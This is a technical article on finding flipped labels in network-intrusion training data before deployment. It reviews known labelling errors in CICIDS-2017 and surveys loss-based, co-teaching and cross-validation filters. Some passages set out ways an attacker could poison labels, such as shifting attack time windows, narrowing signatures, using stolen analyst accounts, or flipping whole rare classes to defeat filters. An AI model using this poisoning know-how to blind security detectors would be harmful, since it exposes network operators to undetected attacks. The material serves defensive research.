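# Finding flipped labels in network-intrusion training data before deployment

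## Where intrusion-detection labels come from and how they are corrupted

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that inspects network traffic and reports attacks. Older systems compare traffic with hand-written rules. Many newer ones learn from examples. Engineers collect past traffic, label each piece (for example, "benign" or "port scan"), and train a model to predict the labels of new traffic. If someone changes the labels on a kind of attack to "benign" before training, the model learns to treat that attack as normal traffic, and the deployed system does not report it.

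Defenders can search the training data for such labels before deployment. They can look for examples that are hard for the model to fit, examples whose labels differ from the predictions of models trained on other parts of the data, or examples that independent sources label differently. How well these methods work depends on how the wrong labels arose, and intrusion data contains many wrong labels that no attacker put there.

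### From packets to flows

Most of these detectors take flows as input, not raw packets. A flow is the packets exchanged in one connection, summarised as a row of features such as duration and byte counts. The best-documented program for grouping packets into flows is CICFlowMeter, which was used to produce the benchmark dataset CICIDS-2017. *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization* (Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2018) describes how the dataset was built from five days of staged attacks and simulated office traffic. CICFlowMeter puts two packets in the same flow when they share a pair of addresses, a pair of ports and a transport protocol. When a packet fits no active flow, the program opens a new one and records that packet's sender as the flow's source. It closes the flow after 120 seconds or at the end of the connection.

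Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read CICFlowMeter's source code and found that it closed TCP flows too early. A TCP connection ends when both sides have sent a packet with the FIN flag, which signals that the sender has no more data, but CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The leftover packets, usually two, then formed a separate flow that was given the same label as the real one. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. A fragment of a denial-of-service attack, for example, was labelled as an attack even though it showed no attack behaviour.

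Direction errors do more harm to labels, because labelling rules depend on which machine was the source. If the capture file places the server's reply before the client's opening packet, CICFlowMeter records the victim as the source. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes* (2022), Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues reported misordered and duplicated packets in the recording. Pekar and Jozsa counted them in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). Duplicates made up 3.6% to 6.1% of the packets on the four days with attacks. Misordered packets were far rarer, peaking at 0.09% on Wednesday, the day of the denial-of-service attacks. Packets tend to be recorded out of order when traffic is heavy, so misordering is concentrated around the attacks.

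### From flows to labels

The makers of CICIDS-2017 launched the attacks themselves, so they knew which machines took part and when. A script gave the attack's label to every flow between an attacker's address and a victim's address within the attack's time window, and labelled the rest "benign". The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes this as the common method and as prone to mislabelling. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity promised details of the attack timing on its *IDS 2017* page, but Engelen and colleagues found the published times imprecise and had to adjust them before they could reproduce the labels.

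The script labelled flows by address and time without checking their content, so it labelled too many as attacks. Most of the flows under two of the web-attack labels carried no data from the attacker to the victim. Two-thirds of the attempts by infected machines to reach their controller were refused. Once a denial-of-service tool had brought the web server down, its further connection attempts failed but were still labelled as attacks. Engelen and colleagues moved such flows to a new category, "Attempted", which removed the attack label from 9,103 flows. (Their table lists 447,362 for the category, but this appears to be a mistake, because it is exactly the number of benign flows that disappeared in the previous repair.) Whether the original labels were wrong depends on what the detector is for. Engelen and colleagues had in mind a detector that classifies each flow alone and has no information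 about whether a failed connection belongs to a larger campaign. An analyst hunting for infected machines might want the failed connections reported.

The script also missed some attacks entirely, which is a clearer case of mislabeling. According to Pekar and Jozsa's comparison, Lanvin and colleagues' corrected version of Thursday's traffic contains 64,185 port-scan flows. The original and Engelen and colleagues' earlier correction contain none. That earlier correction has 360,264 benign flows for Thursday, so roughly 18% of the day's benign labels were wrong. The percentage is approximate because the two versions divide the traffic into flows slightly differently. No attacker was involved, but the result is close to what an attacker would want, because one kind of attack is missing from the attack labels for a whole day.

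In the GitHub code discussion *Fixes for labelling scripts*, mlanvin (2023) traced missing labels to a clean-up step in the scripts for the corrected data. A flow of a single packet has no gaps between packets, so its timing fields are empty. The script deleted every row with an empty field before it assigned labels. Port scans consist largely of such flows, and almost half of them did not receive their label.

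Labelling rules can also be consistently wrong. In CIDDS-001, another intrusion dataset, a rule marked all traffic from an external server's ports 80 and 443 as "unknown" or "suspicious", with no evidence that any given flow was an attack. Models trained on that label scored nearly 100% on every measure, which *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) treats as a sign of overfitting. Searching for labels that a model cannot learn can miss such errors, because a model can easily learn a consistent mistake.

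Outside a test network, nobody has a schedule of the attacks, so operators need another source of labels. A rule engine compares traffic with signatures of known attacks, and its alerts can serve as labels. An attack without a signature raises no alert and is labelled "benign" by default. A threat-intelligence list contains addresses that attackers have used, but it goes out of date when an address changes hands and omits addresses that nobody has reported yet. Analysts can judge cases that rules and lists cannot, but they are expensive and do not always agree. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, blame the cost of expert labels for the lack of real deployments and for researchers' reliance on the same outdated data. Some attacks would mislead any of these sources for a while. Yang, Zheng and colleagues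 (2026), in *CoLD*, point out that a full attack may begin with traffic that resembles benign activity, and that attackers deliberately use slow or encrypted traffic to maintain that resemblance.

An attacker could change labels at any of the points where honest errors enter. Someone who can edit the attack schedule can relabel thousands of flows by shifting one time window. Someone with access to the rule engine can narrow a signature. A false correction may get into a threat-intelligence list that is open to outside corrections, and someone using a stolen analyst account can close real alerts as false alarms. The crudest method is to edit the label column in the finished table, one of about eighty columns, which requires only write access. These routes are inferred from how the pipeline works, not from recorded incidents.

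An attacker may be able to corrupt labels without access to them. Engelen addressed the direction problem by having CICFlowMeter turn reversed flows around. mlanvin objected that some port scans open with a reply packet by design, so the attacker may have caused a flow to look reversed, and the labelling script should therefore match addresses in both directions. If the script matched only one direction, an attacker could obtain a "benign" label by choosing which packet to send first.

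### What the attacker changes

The threat model from here on is narrower than that last example. The attacker changes the labels on a fraction of the training flows, usually from an attack class to "benign", and leaves the features unchanged. A label changed this way is called a flipped label. Label noise means wrong labels from any cause, including the honest errors above.

Three related attacks fall outside the threat model. In feature alteration, the attacker changes the recorded values of the training flows. In a trigger-based backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the detector later lets through any attack that contains it. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data untouched and disguises the attack traffic once the detector is in use.

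Because the attacker can change only the labels, the defender can use the unchanged features to look for flips. A port scan with a flipped label still has the packet counts and timing of a port scan, so its features will not match its label if enough correctly labelled port scans remain for comparison.

Experiments on label noise mostly replace the attacker with a random process, and a transition table describes that process. Each row is a true class, and the entries give the chance that a flow of that class ends up with each label. The table below does this for three classes at a noise rate of 20%. Under symmetric noise, labels of every class change at random to other classes. Under asymmetric noise, only attack labels change, and they become "benign". (Elsewhere in machine learning, "asymmetric" often covers any noise whose rates differ between classes.)

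| True class | Symmetric: benign | Symmetric: DoS | Symmetric: port scan | Asymmetric: benign | Asymmetric: DoS | Asymmetric: port scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DoS | 10% | 80% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Port scan | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Suppose a correctly labelled dataset has 100,000 flows, of which 10,000 are attacks, and an attacker flips 2,000 of the attack labels to "benign". The dataset now has 92,000 flows labelled benign, and 2.2% of those labels are wrong. The 8,000 remaining attack labels are all correct, so the defender only needs to search the flows labelled benign.

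Symmetric noise at the same 20% rate, with just the two classes "attack" and "benign", also turns 2,000 attack labels into "benign", but it turns 18,000 benign labels into "attack" as well. Of the 26,000 flows then labelled as attacks, 69% are benign. High filter performance on this data mostly reflects an ability to find benign traffic labelled as an attack, whereas the attacker labels attacks as benign.

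A noise rate is ambiguous without its denominator. In the example, the attacker's 2,000 flips are 20% of the attack labels but 2% of all labels.

Asymmetric noise gets the direction of the flips right, but it still gives every flow in a class, such as every port scan, the same chance of being flipped. An attacker can choose which flows to flip. Engelen and colleagues' corrected CICIDS-2017 contains 738 botnet flows and 190 web-attack flows, so an attacker who could flip 2,000 labels could flip all of these with fewer than half of the flips. That would leave no correctly labelled botnet flows to compare with the flipped ones. A result for random flips at a 20% rate is weak evidence about this case, because random flips leave about four-fifths of every class intact.

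### Measuring detectors and filters

For a given class, precision is the share of the flows reported as that class that really belong to it. Recall is the share of the flows of that class that the detector reports. If TP counts the flows correctly reported as the class, FP those wrongly reported as it and FN those missed, then

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

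F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is low when either of them is low. On the original CICIDS-2017, a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.45 on botnet traffic, which gives an F1 of 0.60. Macro F1 is the plain mean of F1 over the classes, so rare attacks count as much as common traffic. Accuracy is the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, and it can be high even when the detector misses rare attacks. In the worked example, a detector that classifies every flow as benign has an accuracy of 90% and misses every attack.

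The same two ratios measure how well a filter finds flipped labels. Filter recall is the share of flipped labels that the filter flags, and filter precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. In the worked example, a filter that flagged benign-labelled flows at random would have a precision of 2.2%, and a useful filter has to do much better than that.

These measures show the effect of the faults in CICIDS-2017. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on the original data and on their final version, in which they counted "Attempted" flows as benign. The macro F1 in the last row is the mean of their fifteen class scores.

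| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,271,326 | 1,823,964 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Web cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Macro F1, all 15 classes | | | 0.81 | 0.90 |

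Accuracy was 0.99 both times, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the errors did not matter. Almost all of the gain came from correcting the labels. Repairing the flows alone left macro F1 at about 0.79, slightly below its starting value. The cross-site scripting score is based on only about seven test flows. The correction also changed the test labels as well as the training labels, so part of the improvement may come from a fairer test rather than a better detector.

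Pekar and Jozsa's random forests scored consistently high on the original data, on both corrected versions and on two more that they built themselves. These results seem to conflict with those of Lanvin and colleagues, who put "significant differences" in their title. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites Lanvin and colleagues' work as evidence that the errors change reported performance substantially. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a detector trained and tested on the same faulty version gets credit for repeating the fault. For example, a detector that calls Thursday's port scans benign is scored as correct because they are labeled benign. A high score on every version therefore does not show that the label errors are harmless, and Pekar and Jozsa themselves warn that high performance can obscure flaws in the data.

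### The benchmarks and their answer keys

Of the four datasets that matter most for work on flipped labels, researchers have studied the errors in CICIDS-2017 (over 2.8 million flows in 15 classes) most closely, and they have kept finding more. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* reports a large number of previously undocumented errors in it and in its 2018 successor. Repeated flows are another problem. After *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release, only 7,695 port-scan flows remained, compared with about 159,000 for Friday alone in the corrected versions. A filter that uses only one flow's features cannot detect that two flows have identical features but different labels.

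NSL-KDD is much older and descends from traffic that the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned in the late 1990s. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) audits seven benchmarks but leaves out NSL-KDD because the DARPA traffic has long been known to be faulty. The audit found questionable design in all seven datasets, including BoT-IoT, and wrong labels were among the six recurring faults. BoT-IoT has five classes and 45 features and was recorded on a network of ten hosts. MALTLS-22 contains benign traffic and 22 kinds of encrypted malicious traffic, and Yang and colleagues use it together with a refined, nine-class version of CICIDS-2017.

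Their procedure is typical. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing, corrupt a controlled proportion of the labels in the rest, and leave the test labels unchanged. The experimenter then knows exactly which labels were changed, but this record omits errors that were already in the data. If a filter correctly flags one of Thursday's unlabelled port scans in an uncorrected copy of CICIDS-2017, the flag counts as a false alarm. Measured filter precision on such data can therefore be too low, and a detector that learns to recognise those scans is marked wrong when it detects them in testing.

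## Flagging labels by training loss

A model that has learned what port scans look like will give a port scan labelled "benign" a low probability for that label, and training loss measures how low. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, define as

- loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the label the flow carries. A flow given probability 0.95 for its label has a loss of 0.05, and one given 0.02 has a loss of 3.91. If a flow labelled benign has a loss of 3.91, either the label is wrong or the model is wrong about the traffic. Flagging by loss rests on the assumption that the label is usually at fault.

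### Why a network fits correct labels first

Training a neural network starts with random weights and makes many passes through the data, called epochs. Each step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of flows. Flows with similar features and the same label push the weights in the same direction, so their effects add up. If an attacker has flipped the labels of 20% of the port scans, 80% still push the network towards "port scan" and the other 20% push it towards "benign".

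Suppose the network can recognise port scans as a group but cannot yet tell one scan from another, and that 80% of the scans are correctly labelled "port scan" while 20% have been flipped to "benign". The network has to give every scan the same probabilities, and its average loss is lowest when those probabilities match the label shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Correct labels then have a loss of 0.22 and flipped labels a loss of 1.61. The small-loss principle generalises from such cases to say that, early in training, a label with a low loss is more likely to be correct.

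The gap closes with more training, because the network picks up details of individual flows, such as an exact duration or an odd byte count, and uses them to fit each flipped label as a special case. The loss on the flipped labels then falls towards zero. Exact duplicates with different labels are an exception, because the network gives identical rows identical probabilities and so cannot fit both labels.

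By the same arithmetic, if an attacker flips half of a class, the filter can't tell flipped labels from correct ones because both have a loss of 0.69. If the attacker flips 90% of the class, the flipped labels have a loss of 0.11 and the few correct ones a loss of 2.30, so the filter would flag the correct labels. Random flips at a 20% rate stay far below that level, but an attacker could reach it for botnet traffic in the corrected CICIDS-2017 by flipping 664 chosen labels.

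### The basic procedure

Yao, Niu and colleagues, in *A Robust Malicious Traffic Detection Framework with Low-quality Labeled Data*, apply the principle to network traffic in a simple form:

1. Train the network on all the data, wrong labels included, for 10 warm-up epochs.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss of every flow.
3. Group the flows by the label they carry and sort each group by loss.
4. In each group, keep the labels of the fraction r with the lowest losses and discard the labels of the rest.

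Yao and colleagues set r to 0.5. In the previous section's worked example, that would remove the labels from 46,000 benign-labelled flows to catch at most 2,000 flips. They tested the filter on random flips, both symmetric and asymmetric. They consider loss alone too weak a criterion for malicious traffic, which they describe as obfuscated and redundant, and use this cut only as a rough first pass before a second stage that compares each flow with its neighbours.

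### Scores that average over training

The loss of a single flow jumps about from one epoch to the next, partly because the network sees the batches in random order. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, who classify Android malware into families, smooth out the jumps with a moving average:

- new average = γ × current loss + (1 − γ) × old average

Here γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.1, a single unusual loss moves the average only a tenth of the way toward it. Training already computes the losses, so the averages take almost no extra computation. After pre-training, Zhang and colleagues remove the labels of the d examples with the highest averages.

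The area under the margin (AUM) averages a different quantity. A network produces a raw score for each class before it converts the scores into probabilities. The margin is the raw score for the flow's label minus the highest raw score for any other class, and AUM is the mean margin over T epochs:

- AUM = (1/T) × sum over epochs of [score of the given label − highest score of any other label]

Training on correctly labelled port scans also raises the "port scan" score of a scan whose label was flipped, so its margin stays negative until the network memorises the wrong label. Suppose the margin is −3 for seven epochs and +2 for the last three. The AUM, which is the average over all ten epochs, is −1.5, so the flow still looks suspicious, although the final epoch's margin alone would suggest that the label is correct.

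Pellegrino and colleagues also describe a way to set a threshold specifically for AUM. The defender moves a small part of the data into an invented extra class, so that those labels are certainly wrong, and records the AUM of each of these flows. The defender then uses the 99th percentile of these values as the threshold and treats every ordinary flow below it as mislabelled. This calibration suits random errors better than an attack. If the defender draws the sample at random from traffic that is 90% benign, about nine in ten of the relabelled flows are benign, and their margins may differ from those of a flipped botnet flow.

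Another approach averages loss over random subsets of the data instead of over epochs. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) scores each example by the mean loss of the subsets that contain it. In an illustration with 800 correct and 200 wrong labels, the scores formed two clearly separate groups. The theoretical gap between the group means was only about 0.0015, because one example has little influence on a whole subset's loss. It is unclear from 1,000 examples whether such a small gap would persist in millions of varied flows.

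### Mixtures and paired networks

A fixed keep fraction ignores the shape of the loss distribution. DivideMix, a training method from image classification, uses that shape to place the cut. It models the losses as a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels:

- density of a loss ℓ = π × N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁²) + (1 − π) × N(ℓ; μ₂, σ₂²)
- probability that the label is correct = π × N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁²) / density of ℓ

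N is the Gaussian density, μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two curves, σ₁ and σ₂ are their spreads, and π is the share of labels in the low-loss group. A fitting algorithm estimates all five parameters from the losses, so nobody has to supply a noise rate. The filter flags labels whose probability of being correct falls below a cutoff such as 0.5.

A two-component mixture always produces two groups, so it will split a high-loss group off even a class in which every label is correct. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, found the opposite error. When half the labels in a set of tissue images were wrong, DivideMix put a considerable share of the wrong ones in the group it treated as clean. DivideMix also evaluates the whole training set before each epoch, which Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through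 Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, criticise as slow on large datasets.

Co-teaching deals with a different weakness. A network that chooses its own training examples by loss will keep any wrong label that it has already fitted, and then fit it more closely. Co-teaching trains two networks, A and B, side by side. From each batch, A selects the fraction R with the lowest loss under A's current weights, and B trains on that selection. B does the same for A:

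- selection for B = the R × (batch size) flows with the lowest loss under A
- selection for A = the R × (batch size) flows with the lowest loss under B
- R = 1 − estimated noise rate

The two networks start from different random weights and make partly different mistakes, so one can exclude a wrong label that the other has fitted. To use this as a filter, the defender records which flows the networks repeatedly exclude.

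Sun and colleagues object that Co-teaching assumes the same share of wrong labels in every batch. This assumption fails badly when flips are rare. If 2.2% of benign labels are wrong, a random batch of 128 benign-labelled flows contains about three flips on average, but roughly 6% of such batches contain none. Co-teaching would still exclude three correctly labelled flows from each of those batches.

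### MORSE: suspect labels become missing labels

Deleting a suspect flow also discards its features, which are still intact. *From Grim Reality to Practical Solution*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues, presents MORSE, a method built to sort malware into families. MORSE keeps only the low-loss labels, in which the network has the most confidence, and leaves all other examples in the training set unlabeled.

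MORSE then trains on the mixed set with FixMatch, another method from image classification. *MalMixer* (2024) describes the adaptation. For each unlabelled example, MORSE makes two altered copies, a weak one with 10% of the features replaced and a strong one with 20% replaced. If the network gives some class k a probability above a threshold τ on the weak copy, k becomes a temporary label, or pseudo-label. The network then trains to predict k for the strong copy as well:

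- loss = −ln(probability of k on the strong copy) if the probability of k on the weak copy is at least τ
- loss = 0 otherwise

Applied to traffic, the method could correct a flipped label without anyone inspecting it. Suppose a port scan is labelled benign. Its loss is high, so the method drops the label, and if the network classifies the weak copy as a port scan, the flow goes back into training with that label. The method could also confirm the flip if the network already classifies the flow as benign with high confidence, because the pseudo-label would then be the same as the attacker's label.

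The altered copies are a weak point. *MalMixer* criticises random replacement for largely ignoring what each feature means. The same problem affects flow rows, where changing the packet count but not the byte count can describe traffic that no network could carry. Yao and colleagues argue that traffic has no reasonable counterpart to rotating or cropping an image, so methods that rely on altered copies do not suit it.

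Rare classes also cause trouble. MORSE gives examples from small families more weight so the large ones do not dominate training. Zhang and colleagues found that pseudo-labels in small families are still wrong more often when the classes are unbalanced. Their system, RoMaC, gives those pseudo-labels a very low weight and weights the labelled examples of a class with n members by n^(−μ). With μ = 0.5, one of the 738 botnet flows in the corrected CICIDS-2017 would count about 15 times as much as one of the 159,023 port scans. This extra weight is fairly safe when the attacker only relabels attacks as "benign", because the remaining attack labels are correct. Under symmetric noise, it also multiplies the effect of benign flows mislabelled as a rare attack.

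### Choosing the epoch, the model and the ranking

The filter can use losses from too early in training. Pellegrino and colleagues point out that a network's outputs have no meaningful relation to the labels at the start of training. They study loss functions that give hard examples little or no weight. For the one that ignores hard examples entirely, one epoch of ordinary training beforehand worked best on their images. Because most labels in traffic data are the same, there is also an intermediate stage in which the network has learned only the proportion of each label. In the worked example, where 92% of the labels are "benign", such a network gives every benign label a loss of 0.08, flipped or not, and every attack label a loss of 2.53. The sign of stopping too early is that losses barely vary within a class and the network recognises almost no attacks.

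Stopping training too late is the more familiar mistake. Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the tissue images with half the labels changed at random. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 93.8% but averaged 52.3% over the last five epochs. By then the network had memorised many of the wrong labels, so their losses no longer stood out. A defender can recognise this stage by near-zero losses on almost all training flows and falling performance on held-out flows.

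The held-out labels may contain flips too. Ma and colleagues found that such labels can still be used to choose the epoch at 50% random noise. The epoch with the best accuracy on the unverified labels reached 93.0% on the clean test set, close to the peak. At 90% noise, no epoch produced a useful network. For intrusion data, macro F1 is a better criterion than accuracy for choosing the epoch.

Under some loss functions, the gap in loss between correct and wrong labels survives long training. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) introduces ANTIDOTE, a training objective under which examples with sufficiently high loss stop influencing the weights. With 50% and 80% symmetric noise, the losses of correct and wrong labels moved further apart between epoch 50 and epoch 200. The network had little opportunity to memorise labels that no longer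 affected it. However, a rare attack excluded early in training may never influence the weights again.

There is less evidence on model size. A large network memorises flips sooner, and a very small one may not fit the correct labels well enough for the flips to stand out. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained a two-layer classifier on features from a frozen image model. They attribute the heavy overlap between the losses of correct and wrong labels partly to the classifier's limited capacity, which keeps all the losses within a narrow range. They contrast this with an overlap of 20% to 30% when more of the model can adapt, but they took that range from other papers rather than measuring it in the same experiment. A high loss even on common traffic with trustworthy labels is a sign that the model is too small. If two models of different sizes flag largely different flows, the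 ranking depends more on the model than on the labels.

The defender must also choose whether to rank all flows together or within each class. In a joint ranking, a rare class can have most of the high losses and have all its labels flagged, so the defender should check what share of each class the filter flags. Ranking within classes prevents this, but with a fixed keep fraction it flags the same share of every class, even those that nobody corrupted. If the only concern is attacks relabelled as "benign", the filter can rank only the benign-labelled flows. This avoids flagging correctly labelled rare attacks, but it can still flag unusual benign traffic, such as a nightly backup that resembles data theft and may have as high a loss as a flipped attack.

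### Correct labels with high losses

Recent measurements of how much the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap come from medical images in which researchers planted the errors. Li and Wang used 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, the largest about 54 times the size of the smallest. They measured overlap as the percentage of area that the two loss distributions share, from 0% for fully separate distributions to 100% for identical ones. In the last row of the table, labels were changed to a similar diagnosis, such as melanoma to harmless mole. These errors resemble an attack labelled "benign" more closely than uniformly random errors do.

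| Planted errors | Mean loss, correct labels (spread) | Mean loss, wrong labels (spread) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, any other class | 1.36 (0.66) | 2.23 (0.88) | 53.2% |
| 40%, any other class | 1.58 (0.56) | 2.12 (0.62) | 60.7% |
| 40%, similar class | 1.23 (0.63) | 1.62 (0.80) | 61.0% |

Li and Wang overstate the problem when they conclude that loss cannot separate most of the examples. With equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, the best possible rule misclassifies half of the overlap, or 27% to 31% of the examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Their selection test shows that loss is a useful but unreliable signal. When they kept the 39% of labels with the lowest losses under 40% random noise, 95.2% of the kept labels were correct. When labels were instead changed to similar classes, keeping nearly the same fraction gave 82.2%. When they kept about 60% of the labels, the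 figure fell to 68.4%, compared with 60% for labels picked at random.

When the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap, a larger share of the flagged labels are correct if wrong labels are rare. Assuming the losses in the top row of the table follow two bell curves, a label with a loss of 2.23, the average for a wrong label, has a 69% chance of being correct when 20% of all labels are wrong. The chance rises to 96% when 2.2% are wrong, as among the benign-labelled flows of the worked example. These percentages come from skin-lesion data, but the pattern holds for any data with overlapping losses.

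Traffic classes may separate more cleanly than skin-lesion classes. With clean labels, Li and Wang's ordinary classifier recognised 68% of lesions, averaged over the classes, whereas random forests score above 0.95 on many classes of CICIDS-2017. None of these studies reports a comparable overlap measurement for flows.

The overlap affects rare classes most. Ma and colleagues ran Co-teaching on a smaller set of skin images. They had corrupted 20% of the labels, making confusable images more likely to receive each other's labels. In the largest class, correct labels had clearly lower losses than wrong ones. In two small classes, correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. Co-teaching dropped every correctly labeled example of those two classes early in training, and its accuracy on them was zero.

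Li and Wang saw the same failure at a noise rate of 40%, when labels were changed to similar diagnoses. Co-teaching never recognised three of the eight classes, though its overall accuracy was 68%. Li and Wang blame class imbalance, because co-teaching did not fail this way on blood-cell images with more even class sizes. However, the blood cells are also much easier to classify (98.5% accuracy with clean labels), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of class size.

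Experiments on malware, rather than images, support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues took Windows programs whose true families analysts had established, and replaced some labels with wrong ones that antivirus products had actually assigned. An ordinary network recognised 44% of the test files from Locky, a ransomware family with 57 training files, while Co-teaching+, a later version of Co-teaching, recognised 2%. Rarity may not be the only cause, since the noise rate in that family was 54%. All eight methods they tried had lower overall accuracy on this dataset than the ordinary network. One of the eight, MentorMix, raised accuracy on their Android dataset from 73.0% to 75.5%, although Wu and colleagues present the failure as general.

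### Comparing the loss with the model's uncertainty

Part of the problem is that a raw loss treats doubt and contradiction alike. A network that has hardly seen a rare attack may spread its probability over many classes, and the correct label then has a high loss even though the network favours no other label. Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, compare the loss with the network's uncertainty. Each training example has a trust value α between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and the network trains towards a blend of the given label and its own prediction:

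- target = α × given label + (1 − α) × current prediction

Training adjusts α together with the weights. The slope that determines its direction is

- slope = loss on the given label − entropy of the prediction

Entropy is the expected loss if labels were drawn from the network's own probabilities, so it is high when those probabilities are spread across classes. A positive slope lowers the trust and a negative slope raises it. For example, suppose a flow is labelled benign and the network has only two classes, "benign" and "port scan". If the network gives "benign" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91 and the entropy is 0.10, so the trust falls. If it gives "benign" 0.95, the loss is 0.05 and the entropy is 0.20, so the trust rises. If a network spreads its probability evenly over 15 classes, the loss and entropy are both 2.71, so the slope is zero.

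After five epochs, LiNC fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the trust values. It corrects only the labels in the lowest group and leaves the middle group unchanged because those labels are ambiguous. In preliminary experiments, using two groups changed many correct labels. For the examples being corrected, the network trains on its own predictions for five more epochs, and LiNC then relabels each one with the network's most probable class.

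On one set of abdominal scans with 20% symmetric noise, a wrong label had a lower trust value than a correct one in 98% of random pairs. AUM ranked 87% of the pairs correctly. The separation was still visible at 50% noise, with more overlap near the boundary. Moturu and colleagues used only symmetric noise, so they did not test flips from "attack" to "benign" or flips chosen by an attacker.

Sun and colleagues' filter gives rare but correctly labelled examples another way to pass. It measures how far the prediction diverges from the label, adjusts the threshold for each class during training, and also takes into account how well the nearest neighbours' labels fit. The neighbour check helps a rare attack only if its neighbours are labelled correctly.

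Both corrections still depend on the network's predictions. If the network classifies a rare attack as normal traffic with high confidence, the correct attack label has a high loss and the prediction has low entropy, just as with a flipped label. If an attacker flips only the labels of attack flows that already resemble normal traffic, the new labels have low losses from the start, and LiNC would treat them as more reliable.

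## Flagging labels by disagreement among models trained on data splits

A loss filter scores each flow with a network that trains on that flow's label, so it has to compute the scores before the network memorises the flipped labels. Some models memorise labels from the start. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives a flow the label of the most similar flow in its training data. If the flow is itself in that data, it is its own nearest neighbour, and the classifier returns its existing label even if an attacker flipped it. To use such a model, the defender has to exclude each flow from the training data of the model that checks its label.

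### Out-of-fold predictions

An out-of-fold prediction is a prediction for a flow by a model that did not see that flow in training. The usual way to get one for every flow is k-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the training data into k parts, or folds, of about equal size.
2. Set one fold aside and train a model on the other k − 1.
3. Use that model to predict a label, or a probability for each class, for every flow in the fold set aside.
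4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
5. Compare each flow's label with its prediction.

In the worked example of 100,000 flows, four folds mean that each model trains on 75,000 flows and predicts labels for the other 25,000. With random folds, each model's training data includes about 1,500 of the attacker's 2,000 flipped labels, so the models still learn from corrupted labels. But a flow's own label no longer affects its prediction. The prediction for a flipped port scan depends on the other port scans, most of which still have the right label if the attacker flipped 20% of them at random.

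More folds leave more data for training each model but require more compute. Ten folds give each model 90% of the data and require ten training runs. Losing training data to the split matters most for rare classes. The corrected CICIDS-2017 has 27 cross-site scripting flows, so with four folds each model trains on about 20 of them.

Out-of-fold probabilities also avoid a model's overconfidence on its own training examples. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) uses a warm-up classifier for the same purpose. This avoids repeated training but again depends on stopping before the model memorises the labels.

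### Majority and consensus filters

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on the same folds, so that each example got three out-of-fold predictions. A majority filter flags a label when more than half of the models disagree with it, and a consensus filter flags it only when all of them do. They reasoned that all kinds of model should disagree with a wrong label, while at least one kind may learn a correctly labelled exception.

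If each of m models disputes a label with probability q, and the models err independently, then

- chance that the majority filter flags the label = sum over j > m/2 of (m choose j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(m − j)
- chance that the consensus filter flags the label = q^m

With three models, the majority filter flags a label with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³ and the consensus filter with probability q³, where q is the probability that each model disputes the label. Suppose q is 0.8 for a flipped label and 0.1 for a correct one. The majority filter then flags a flipped label with probability 0.896 and a correct one with probability 0.028. For the consensus filter, the probabilities are 0.512 and 0.001. The table applies these probabilities to the 92,000 benign-labelled flows of the worked example.

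| Filter | Flipped labels flagged (of 2,000) | Correct labels flagged (of 90,000) | Filter recall | Filter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1,600 | 9,000 | 80% | 15% |
| Majority of three | 1,792 | 2,520 | 90% | 42% |
| Consensus of three | 1,024 | 90 | 51% | 92% |

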